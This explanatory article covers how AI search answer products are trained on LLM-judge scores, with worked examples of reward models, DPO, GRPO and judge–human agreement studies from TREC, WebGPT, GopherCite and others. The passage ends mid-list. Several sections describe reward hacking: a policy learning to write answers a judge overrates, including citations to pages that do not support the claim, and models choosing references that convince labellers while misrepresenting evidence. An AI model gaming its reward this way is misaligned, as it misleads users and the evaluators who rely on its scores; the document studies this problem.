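# Training AI search and answer products on the scores of LLM judges

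## How does a score on an answer become a training signal?

An answer product is a search service that retrieves documents and writes a direct answer to a query, usually with citations, whereas older search engines returned only a list of links. Examples include Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the AI search inside RedNote, a Chinese social media app. A large language model (LLM) writes the answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Having people check the quality of the answers is slow and expensive, so the makers of answer products increasingly use another language model, the judge, to score them. Some also train the answering model on the judge's scores.

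### From a query to a cited answer

Google's documentation for website owners gives the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google's model writes several related queries, on herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention, and runs them all at once, which Google calls query fan-out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers other ways to build the search, such as splitting a question into parts, adding related terms, or drafting a hypothetical answer and looking for pages that resemble it.

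A search returns more material than an answer can use, so the model has to select from it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how RedNote's model, SearchLLM, does this. The model writes an intent plan that splits the query into facets and lists the evidence each facet needs. It then filters a pool of candidates (RedNote posts, web pages and the output of real-time tools) down to a small set that covers the facets without repetition, and writes the answer from that set. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds a step between retrieval and writing, in which software extracts usable text from each page. If the extracted text is garbled, the page can't support anything in the answer, even if it looks fine in a browser.

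In one instruction template, reproduced in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), the model must use only the supplied search results, put a citation immediately after every sentence, and cite only results that fully support the sentence. Despite these instructions, the model may still cite a page that doesn't contain the claim, which is one reason to score the answers and train on the scores.

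Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In an answer product, the situation (x) is the query and the retrieved evidence, and the action (y) is the whole answer. Wu and colleagues also include the session's earlier turns in x and the intent plan in y, so a score in their system can change how the model plans as well as how it writes.

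### Launch decisions and weight updates

Not every score is used to train a model. In *AIRS*, Jagnik, Yang and colleagues describe how Google uses scores to decide on changes to Search, which it can do without using them to adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model writes. Engineers send a sample of queries to two versions of the search system, one with the change and one without. Human raters or LLM judges, which Google calls autoraters, rate the results, and the pipeline averages the difference between the two versions over the sample. Engineers use that average to judge whether the change improves quality and is worth launching. A single metric, the quality of the web pages in the results, accounts for more than 100 million rating requests a day.

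The judge's errors have different effects when its scores change the model's weights than when they are used to compare two versions before launch. In a launch comparison, random errors mostly average out over thousands of queries, and errors that affect both versions equally cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A person also reviews the result before anything ships. In training, random errors still average out to some extent, but consistent ones don't, because the updated model writes the next batch of answers, and whatever the judge overrates will be a little more common in that batch.

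### What a judge returns

A judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that specifies what to assess. In the simplest format, it reads one answer and returns a number, which Wu and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. The number may represent overall quality or something narrower, such as how often the cited pages support the sentences that cite them (citation support) or how many of the key facts (nuggets) the answer contains.

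A judge can also compare two answers to the same query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known prompt for this from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The judge sees the question and both answers, writes a short explanation, and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The prompt includes instructions not to let the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names influence the verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that skips the explanation and uses the probabilities the judge model assigns to the two labels. This gives a graded preference that distinguishes a 95% choice from a 55% choice.

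The remaining format is a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one and that is often written for a single query. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating rubrics on science questions. The prompt specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should do and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A small rubric for the lawn query might give 5 points for a treatment that the retrieved pages support, 3 for a warning about damage to the grass and 2 for putting the main advice first. An answer that has the treatment and the right order but no warning earns 7 points out of 10, or 0.7.

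All three formats can produce a single number, but they differ in what else a person can inspect. With the rubric, an engineer can see that the missing warning lowered the score by 0.3. Wu and colleagues say that scalar reward models, which give a response one overall score, take little compute to run, but that nobody can tell from the score how the model weighed safety against helpfulness.

### Imitating the best answers

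The most direct way to train a model on scores is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers use the judge's scores to choose example answers, then train the model to imitate them. For each token in an example, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that token a higher probability after the tokens before it.

Lambert calls the usual procedure rejection sampling. The policy writes many answers to each query, commonly 10 to 30 or more, a model scores them, and the selected answers become the training data for SFT. The selection rule affects which queries stay in that data. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the best answer to each prompt leaves all five prompts in the training set. Keeping the five highest scores overall takes two answers from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. In an answer product, the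 second rule would drop the queries on which the policy does worst or the judge is strictest.

SFT also discards information because it never trains the policy on the losing answers. In the web edition of the RLHF Book, Lambert contrasts SFT with preference methods, which work on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid.

### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to one query and a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning based on labels from people is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a language model supplies the labels, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has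 low noise and high bias. This means an LLM judge that labels the same pair twice will usually give the same label, even when that label is wrong.

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Engineers usually start from a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y). The pairs contain no numbers, only winners and losers, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

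P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y⁺ is the answer with the winning label and y⁻ is the other one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the other answer, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't account for whether the label was right. If a judge always picks the longer answer, the reward model can reach a low loss by learning to give longer answers higher scores.

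Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Mahan and colleagues explain that the reward model and the best policy under it are mathematically interchangeable, so the policy can be trained on the pairs directly. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r(x, y) with β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy made before this stage of training and β is a constant. An answer's reward then depends on how much more likely it is under π than under π₀. Training is simpler because the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, but basic DPO doesn't score the new answers the policy would write as it changes.

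### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own fresh answers. The policy writes an answer, a reward model or a judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats over many batches. The standard objective has two parts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The first part is the average reward over queries and the answers the policy writes. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen reference model π₀, usually the model after SFT. The divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy. Suppose the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a particular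 answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty for that answer is about 0.15, which reduces a score of 0.9 to about 0.75.

The penalty is there because the policy starts out writing competently, and strong optimisation can ruin that. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and fluent reasoning with badly wrong answers among the results of runs that went wrong. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, leaving it less room to change in ways that raise the reward. Because the penalty measures only distance from what the reference model would have written, it is the same for a real improvement as for an equally distant trick that fools the judge.

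### A worked example with GRPO

Some reinforcement learning methods train an additional model to predict how much reward to expect, so that they can tell a good result from an ordinary one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to one query, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison. Each answer gets an advantage:

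advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective also includes the KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits how much one batch can change the policy.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the lawn query and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The last answer, D, deserves its 0.3 because it cites a page that doesn't support its main advice. If the judge misses this and gives D 0.9 instead, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.17.

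| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.7 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.9 | +0.90 |

The judge's one mistake changed all four advantages. The update now reinforces D's flaw as strongly as A's quality. B has the same text and score as before, but its advantage has changed sign, so the update discourages an answer it should have encouraged. It also pushes C down more than three times as strongly as before.

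A judge that adds 0.05 to every score in the group does no harm, because the mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. Small differences between scores are more of a worry. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches any spread to the same size, so scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce the same four advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the judge can't reliably tell a 0.61 answer from a 0.59 one, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so near-ties produce small updates. B would still get a negative advantage under Dr. GRPO, because its score is below the inflated mean.

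The usual form of GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If D has five well-supported sentences and one with a bad citation, a correct score lowers the probability of all six, while the mistaken score raises it. Over many groups, the policy can still learn which sentences matter, but only if the judge's scores reflect them.

### The score and the quality it stands for

The score r(x, y) in these formulas is whatever the judge or reward model returned. It is a proxy reward, a measurable score that training uses in place of the quality the makers want. For an answer product, that quality is roughly whether the answer is true, whether the sources support it and whether it helps the person who asked.

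When a judge scores the policy's answers directly, the judge's errors become part of the training signal. A judge can instead label pairs of answers, which are used to train a reward model that then scores the policy's answers. Errors can enter at both steps, and the reward model may have to score answers unlike any in its training pairs. Lambert believes that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the final model will be, and cites the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Raising the reward score without improving the answers is called reward hacking.

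Lambert separates this problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. More varied training queries are a standard remedy for overfitting, but they would not help with answer D. If the judge regularly misses unsupported citations, a policy trained on a million queries will get very good at writing answers that this judge scores highly, on new queries as well as old ones, and some of those answers will cite pages that don't support them.

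## What do judges measure in a search answer, and how well do they agree with people?

A judge of search answers usually counts the useful facts in the answer and the citations that support its claims. The scores are simple fractions made from these counts, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### Facts and citations

Nuggets are the key facts a good answer should contain. Evaluators used to write them as short statements, but many now write each one as a question with its accepted answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the height of the Statue of Liberty, which is 305 feet or 93 metres. If each figure were a separate statement, the same fact would count twice, so the nugget is written as one question that accepts either figure.

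The trusted set of nuggets for a query is called the gold set, and in the most careful evaluations people write it after reading the relevant documents. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, use it in three of their four measures:

Nugget recall = gold nuggets covered / all gold nuggets

Nugget density = gold nuggets covered / sentences in the answer

Relevant sentences = sentences that contain a nugget / all sentences

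Citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose the lawn query has five gold nuggets: a suitable herbicide, when to apply it, how to weed without chemicals, how to keep weeds from coming back, and a warning about spraying in hot weather. An answer product writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Nuggets covered | Cited page |
|---|---|---|
| A selective herbicide applied in autumn kills dandelions and spares the grass. | Herbicide, timing | Page A contains both facts |
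| You can pull up a small patch by hand in about ten minutes. | Weeding without chemicals | Page B recommends hand-pulling but gives no time |
| Mowing high keeps new weeds from taking hold. | Prevention | Page C covers only fertiliser |
| A green lawn is a pleasure all year round. | None | No citation |

The answer covers four of the five nuggets, so its nugget recall is 0.8. It has four sentences, so its nugget density is 1.0. Three of those sentences contain a nugget, so the share of relevant sentences is 0.75. Only page A supports everything in the sentence that cites it, so citation support is one in three, or 0.33. Deleting the last sentence would raise the density to 1.33 and the share of relevant sentences to 1, without changing nugget recall or citation support.

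Some evaluations give half credit to a borderline case like page B. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit systems for a shared task and trained assessors grade the output. Its RAG Track covers retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for what an answer product does. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The lawn answer earns 1.5 points. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations, giving 1.5/3 = 0.5. Weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences, giving 1.5/4 = 0.375, which is lower because the last sentence cites nothing.

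Groundedness combines the two kinds of count by crediting a fact only if a citation backs it. In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a nugget is grounded if the answer cites a document that contains it. The lawn answer has three grounded nuggets out of five by this definition, including hand-pulling, which page B recommends. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) requires the sentence itself to be grounded in its citations. If partial support doesn't count, the hand-pulling sentence fails because "ten minutes" is unsupported, which leaves two nuggets. The same answer scores 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 for the facts it covers, depending on the definition.

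Systems that score higher on citations can also score lower on facts. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report a strict form of nugget recall that counts only essential facts, and only if the answer states them fully. Assessors graded 20 systems this way. The system with the lowest recall, 0.06, had the highest weighted citation precision of any system, 0.84. The system with the highest recall, 0.39, had a weighted citation precision of only 0.36. A product trained on citation support alone could raise its score by writing sentences that closely follow a source, even if they leave out most of what the reader needs.

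### Google's AI Rater Service

None of these measures depends on whether the cited page is accurate. An answer that faithfully repeats an inaccurate page gets full marks for citation support. Google rates the quality of web pages separately, and most public information about its judges concerns those ratings.

Google's human raters have to master a guideline document of more than 180 pages. To rate a page, they look into the website's reputation and the expertise of whoever made it, and a batch of ratings takes days. According to Jagnik and colleagues, AI Overviews and AI Mode increased the demand for ratings because evaluations now have to cover text that Google's models write, including its accuracy, and because engineers keep developing new metrics for these products. Google began building LLM-based raters in 2023. Its teams now maintain hundreds of them, most with fewer than 10 billion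 parameters, and a system called the AI Rater Service (AIRS) runs them. A few hundred large experiments, each with up to a few hundred thousand queries, generate 100 million requests for page-quality ratings a day.

Engineers built that judge by fine-tuning a foundation model such as Gemini on human ratings, which run from −1 (very bad) to 3 (very good). The resulting small model reads text and returns only a score. Training mainly minimised the squared difference between the model's score and the human one. Models trained that way alone did badly at the ends of the scale, where mistakes matter most, so the engineers added a second objective that rewards matching the extreme ratings. They also found that the text visible on the results page wasn't enough to judge a page by, so the judge receives the content of the page itself, as a human rater would by clicking through.

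Jagnik and colleagues say the judge performs on par with an average pool of human raters but has not matched Google's most skilled experts. Matching an average pool is a reasonable standard for replacing average raters, but a weaker one for a judge whose scores guide a product's development, because the judge has learned from ratings that experts would sometimes correct. To watch for this, Google compares human and AI ratings on a fixed set of queries over time and sends a sample of results from current experiments to human experts.

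The paper describes ratings that guide development and launch decisions, but it does not say that Google trains the model behind AI Overviews or AI Mode on them. The closest it comes is a scheduling rule that can give priority to an evaluation engineers are using to release a new model checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Ratings could therefore influence which version ships without being used as a reward. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) does describe reinforcement learning for AI Mode that rewards statements likely to be accurate and "backed up by inputs", but it doesn't name AIRS or say what computes the reward.

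### How often a judge and a person agree on one citation

The best public evidence on judging generated answers comes from TREC. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with NIST's assessors on answers that 45 submitted systems gave to 36 queries. For each sentence, GPT-4o and an assessor read the first passage cited and chose whether it gave full, partial or no support. On 22 of the queries, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and 56% of their 6,742 labels matched. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and 72% matched. The 72% is weaker evidence of agreement because an assessor who has seen a label may just accept it.

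Two raters who assigned the three labels at random, in the proportions that GPT-4o and the assessors used, would match about 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. On that scale, 56% agreement is about 0.33.

GPT-4o also tended to be more lenient than the assessors, finding no support in only 18% of cases compared with their 35%. It sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage was on the same topic as the sentence but supported none of it, and sometimes missed an unsupported claim at the end of a sentence. Under the scoring above, a citation to a page on the right subject could get half a point even if the page didn't support the sentence at all.

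The assessors made mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person impartially recheck 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. Among those from the 22 queries that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a fact in the middle of a passage. Others had marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because they already believed it. So human error explains part of the disagreement, though we can't tell how much from one person's recheck.

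A second language model does little to settle who was right. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B relabelled from scratch the cases where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, and had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models may have agreed because they were usually right or because they made the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

Newer judges still give higher scores than people do. In the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to judge citations. It gave the best-supported system a weighted precision of 0.95, while human assessors gave it 0.84. For another system, the model's score was 0.68 and the assessors' was 0.41. GRPO would cancel out a bonus that was the same for every answer to a query, but here one system gained 0.11 and the other 0.27.

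The same pattern appears when judges check answers for nuggets, the essential facts an answer should state. All 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the checking than when human assessors did, using the same nuggets. The two systems that people had ranked first and second rose from 0.39 and 0.37 to 0.48 and 0.50, which reversed their order.

### Why judges do better at ranking systems

Published results for LLM judges often look much better than a 56% match because they measure something easier. For example, UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Microsoft Bing's relevance assessor, uses GPT-4o to rate how well a retrieved passage fits a query, from 0 to 3. It rates the source material for an answer, not the answer itself. *UMBRELA* (2024) tested it on five years of earlier TREC data and found significant correlations with human assessments.

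In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used UMBRELA in a live evaluation of 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. They ranked the systems once with UMBRELA's ratings and once with those of NIST's assessors, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When they ranked the systems by a standard score for the top 20 results, averaged over 27 queries, tau was 0.890. If there are no ties, the two rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs of systems. When they ranked the systems separately for each query, tau averaged 0.553, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

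Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose one answer is truly 0.1 better than another, and the judge's score for any answer is typically off by 0.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the judge picks the better answer about 64% of the time. Now suppose one system's answers are 0.1 better on average over 100 queries. The judge's individual scores are no more accurate, but averaging shrinks the errors by a factor of ten, so the judge picks the better system more than 99.9% of the time.

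Upadhyay and colleagues report that in the 2025 track, automatic relevance ratings ranked the search systems in much the same order as the assessors' ratings did. But the best automatic method submitted for labelling single passages matched the assessors on only 34% of labels, with a kappa of 0.21. The five-level scale makes exact matches harder, but kappa already allows for chance agreement.

Launch decisions depend on averages, so a high tau is good evidence for using a judge in those decisions. Preference pairs and GRPO compare answers to a single query, so the figures for single queries and single labels matter more for training. GPT-4o's overrating of pages on the right subject is also a consistent error, so it doesn't average out over a large training run.

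The mix of systems also affects agreement, because a ranking that includes some very weak systems is easy to get mostly right. Li and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Clarke and Dietz in which tau fell from 0.89 across 75 systems to 0.51 across the top 20. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so they are probably closer in quality than the full set of TREC systems was. Dietz and colleagues note that agreement also falls when the systems contain the judge's own components.

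Error increases as models do more of the evaluation. When Li and colleagues had a language model write the nuggets, the resulting rankings had a tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written nuggets. Tau was 0.505 against rankings in which people had also checked the answers for nuggets. In the 2025 track, the strict score for essential facts agreed best with people when a model only checked answers against nuggets that people had edited. It agreed least when models also selected the documents and wrote the nuggets. A training pipeline that generates its own queries and nuggets is at the low end of this range of agreement.

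### What the judge has to see

Every judge in the TREC comparisons had access to the passage it was judging against, but many judges in use don't. General-purpose judges often get only the user's prompt and the answer, without the pages the answer product retrieved.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on what it sees by keeping the judge fixed and changing its input. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs when it saw only the answer, but flagged the error when it also saw the passages. If a judge that saw only the answers supplied the reward, the model being trained would not be penalized for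 falsely claiming that its sources lacked the information.

Giving judges the source documents improved their accuracy far more than using a more expensive model did. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 claims to three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims the judge catches and the share of good claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

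The researchers then gave a model the judge's criticism of its answer and had it revise the answer once. They scored the revision with an automatic check that involved no judge. For comparison, they also told the model to revise without giving it any criticism.

| Share correct | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
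| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No criticism, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |

In the first two tests, answers got worse when they were revised on the advice of a judge that lacked the relevant material. Arithmetic answers also got worse, but the loss was within the noise. The damage was greatest in following instructions, where the revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the original responses had met. In a smaller run with three rounds of advice, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%. These conditions were unusually harsh because the judge saw the response but not the instructions. When Kumar and colleagues showed it the user's request and hid only the detailed requirements, one round of advice still lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

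Question answering is the task closest to search, because the judge saw the question and the answer and lacked only the supporting text. The result is less clear than the table suggests. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the judge's advice and by 3.0 points with no advice, so revising alone may have caused most of the drop. In a repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, advice given without the supporting text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while advice given with the text raised it by 15.7. The first judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gained only 1.3 points from the same text, which is within the noise, so how much the text helps depends on the judge.

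These experiments changed answers but not the model's weights, so they don't show how much damage the same judge would do if its scores were the training reward. They do show that a judge without the pages can't tell whether a citation is supported, so it scores how plausible the answer sounds. In another question-answering test, a judge that saw the question but not the supporting text rejected 54% of the correct answers, compared with 15% when it had the text. With neither the question nor the text, it rejected only 20%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different, although the prompts also differed in wording. In a search product, this would probably affect answers about recent information most, since the retrieved page may be newer than the judge's training data.

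A judge may not need the full pages to check an answer. On a set of answers written from retrieved passages, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of its ability to find errors. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. But giving the judge the source for a different question raised false alarms to 20.9 per error-free answer, from 12.4 with no source at all. A judge that reads a fresh copy of a page could have a milder form of this problem if the page has changed since the policy used it.

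A model answer is a poor substitute for the pages when a query has many good answers. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary to the source article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began to reject true sentences that the summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, adding that answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. The lawn query is more like the news summaries, so a judge with a model answer about herbicides might mark down good advice on pulling weeds by hand, even if the judge also has a page that recommends it.

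## How are judge scores used to select training examples and train reward models?

The first answer products to learn from preferences used human judgments. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a model to support its answers with quotations from the web and paid people to compare the answers. Later researchers kept most of the procedure but replaced the human labellers with an LLM judge.

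### Learning from people's comparisons

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. By imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations, the model learned to search Bing, follow links, save quotations and write answers that cited them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The citations made the comparisons easier because labellers could check whether a quotation supported a claim without researching the subject.

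The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one to show. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, but every answer takes more compute to produce. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. The best-of-64 answers beat the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

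*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. It backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. Raters compared two answers at a time, marking whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the better one. DeepMind trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 of these pairs. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

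| How GopherCite produced the answer | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Each figure is based on about 120 questions and has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, which is too wide to show which kind of training works better with best-of-n. The gain from picking the best of many answers is much larger than that margin. The reward scores also helped identify questions that GopherCite should decline to answer. When it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of factual questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining answers were plausible and supported.

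The raters and the reward model were given only the quotation, not the whole page, so they couldn't detect a quotation taken out of context. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure encouraged a model to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even if these misrepresented the evidence. An answer could also be supported but false. GopherCite was tested on a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Raters found 59.3% of its answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

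### RAG-Reward puts a judge in the labeller's place

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses. For each prompt, they picked two models at random from a pool of 12, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4, and had each write a response. The prompts came from three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising BBC articles. Only the first is close to search.

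GPT-4o compared the two responses on one criterion at a time. The criteria were hallucination (claims that the supplied material doesn't contain), comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for the web questions only, attribution to sources. The response that won on more criteria won the pair, and the researchers discarded ties. A restaurant description that invented a detail could therefore still win by being more comprehensive and more concise. In practice, the winning response was almost always better on hallucination too.

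The researchers used 35,000 of these pairs to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, with the Bradley–Terry loss. On new pairs, it gave the higher score to GPT-4o's choice 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% to 78.1% for eleven existing reward models. This comparison favours the new model, because GPT-4o labelled both its training pairs and the test pairs. An existing model would have lost points for disagreeing with GPT-4o even when it was right.

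To check GPT-4o's labels, people compared 100 pairs from each task using the same procedure. They agreed with GPT-4o on 71% of the pairs overall and 68% of those from web questions. When GPT-4o was shown its earlier verdicts and asked to reconsider, it kept 93% of them, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy.

The reward model copies the judge imperfectly, so it may agree with people less often than the judge does. On the web questions, the reward model matched GPT-4o's label 84.8% of the time, and GPT-4o's label matched people's 68% of the time. If the reward model's disagreements with GPT-4o are independent of GPT-4o's disagreements with people, the reward model matches people on about 63% of pairs (0.848 × 0.68 + 0.152 × 0.32). The true figure could be higher, because training on thousands of labels can average out some of the judge's random mistakes.

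Zhang and colleagues call the next stage RLHF, although GPT-4o supplied the labels and the method was one round of rejection sampling. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, each wrote 16 responses to each of about 3,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best response to each prompt for SFT. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on new prompts, so a win rate of 50% would mean no change.

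| Evaluator and task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all tasks | 71.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 63.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward model, restaurant descriptions | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, restaurant descriptions | 54.4% | 57.8% |

Both evaluators found an improvement, but on restaurant descriptions it was much larger when measured by the reward model than by GPT-4o. Some of what the policies learned there improved their results with the reward model but not with GPT-4o, the judge it was trained to imitate. Neither win rate is independent evidence of improvement, because GPT-4o's labels influenced the training. The researchers also did not have people compare the new responses with the old ones.

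### How much does the judge's choice add to rejection sampling?

When a policy improves after rejection sampling, the judge may not be the reason, since fine-tuning on the model's own acceptable outputs might help even if they were picked at random. *GraphForge* (2026) tested this on agents that do office work with files, which is a different task from search but uses the same selection step. The policy made four attempts at each task, and the researchers built three training sets from the same 462 tasks. The first set used the attempt preferred by a judge that had a rubric and directions to the evidence for each criterion, the second used the attempt preferred by a judge with only the rubric, and the third used an attempt chosen at random.

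| Change in score after training | Judge with evidence | Judge with rubric only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, first agent program | +4.0 | +2.5 | +1.1 |
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, second agent program | +4.0 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench II, first agent program | +1.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench II, second agent program | +0.9 | 0.0 | −3.1 |

The judge with evidence beat random choice in all four rows of the table, while the judge with only the rubric did so in two. Results on a third benchmark, GDPVal, were too noisy to show which method was better. The differences in the table are also small, but they fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that judges need the source material.

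Even the better judge barely penalized bad citations. When the researchers deleted a worksheet that a criterion depended on, the judge's score for that criterion fell by 0.377. When they corrupted a citation, it fell by only 0.013, less than the 0.016 by which scores for unrelated criteria typically moved. SFT treats every token of a chosen example as correct, so a winning answer with a wrong citation trains the policy to write that citation. If the judge can't detect bad citations, sampling more answers per query won't help it pick the one with better citations.

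### Training directly on judged pairs

DPO uses the losing answer as well. Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, used it to train an agent that searches repeatedly before writing a cited answer. They proceeded in four steps:

1. The untrained agent answered each of 1,000 questions 20 times.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini scored every answer for clarity and insightfulness. For half of the questions it also scored factuality, using key points drawn from pages that search users had clicked on.
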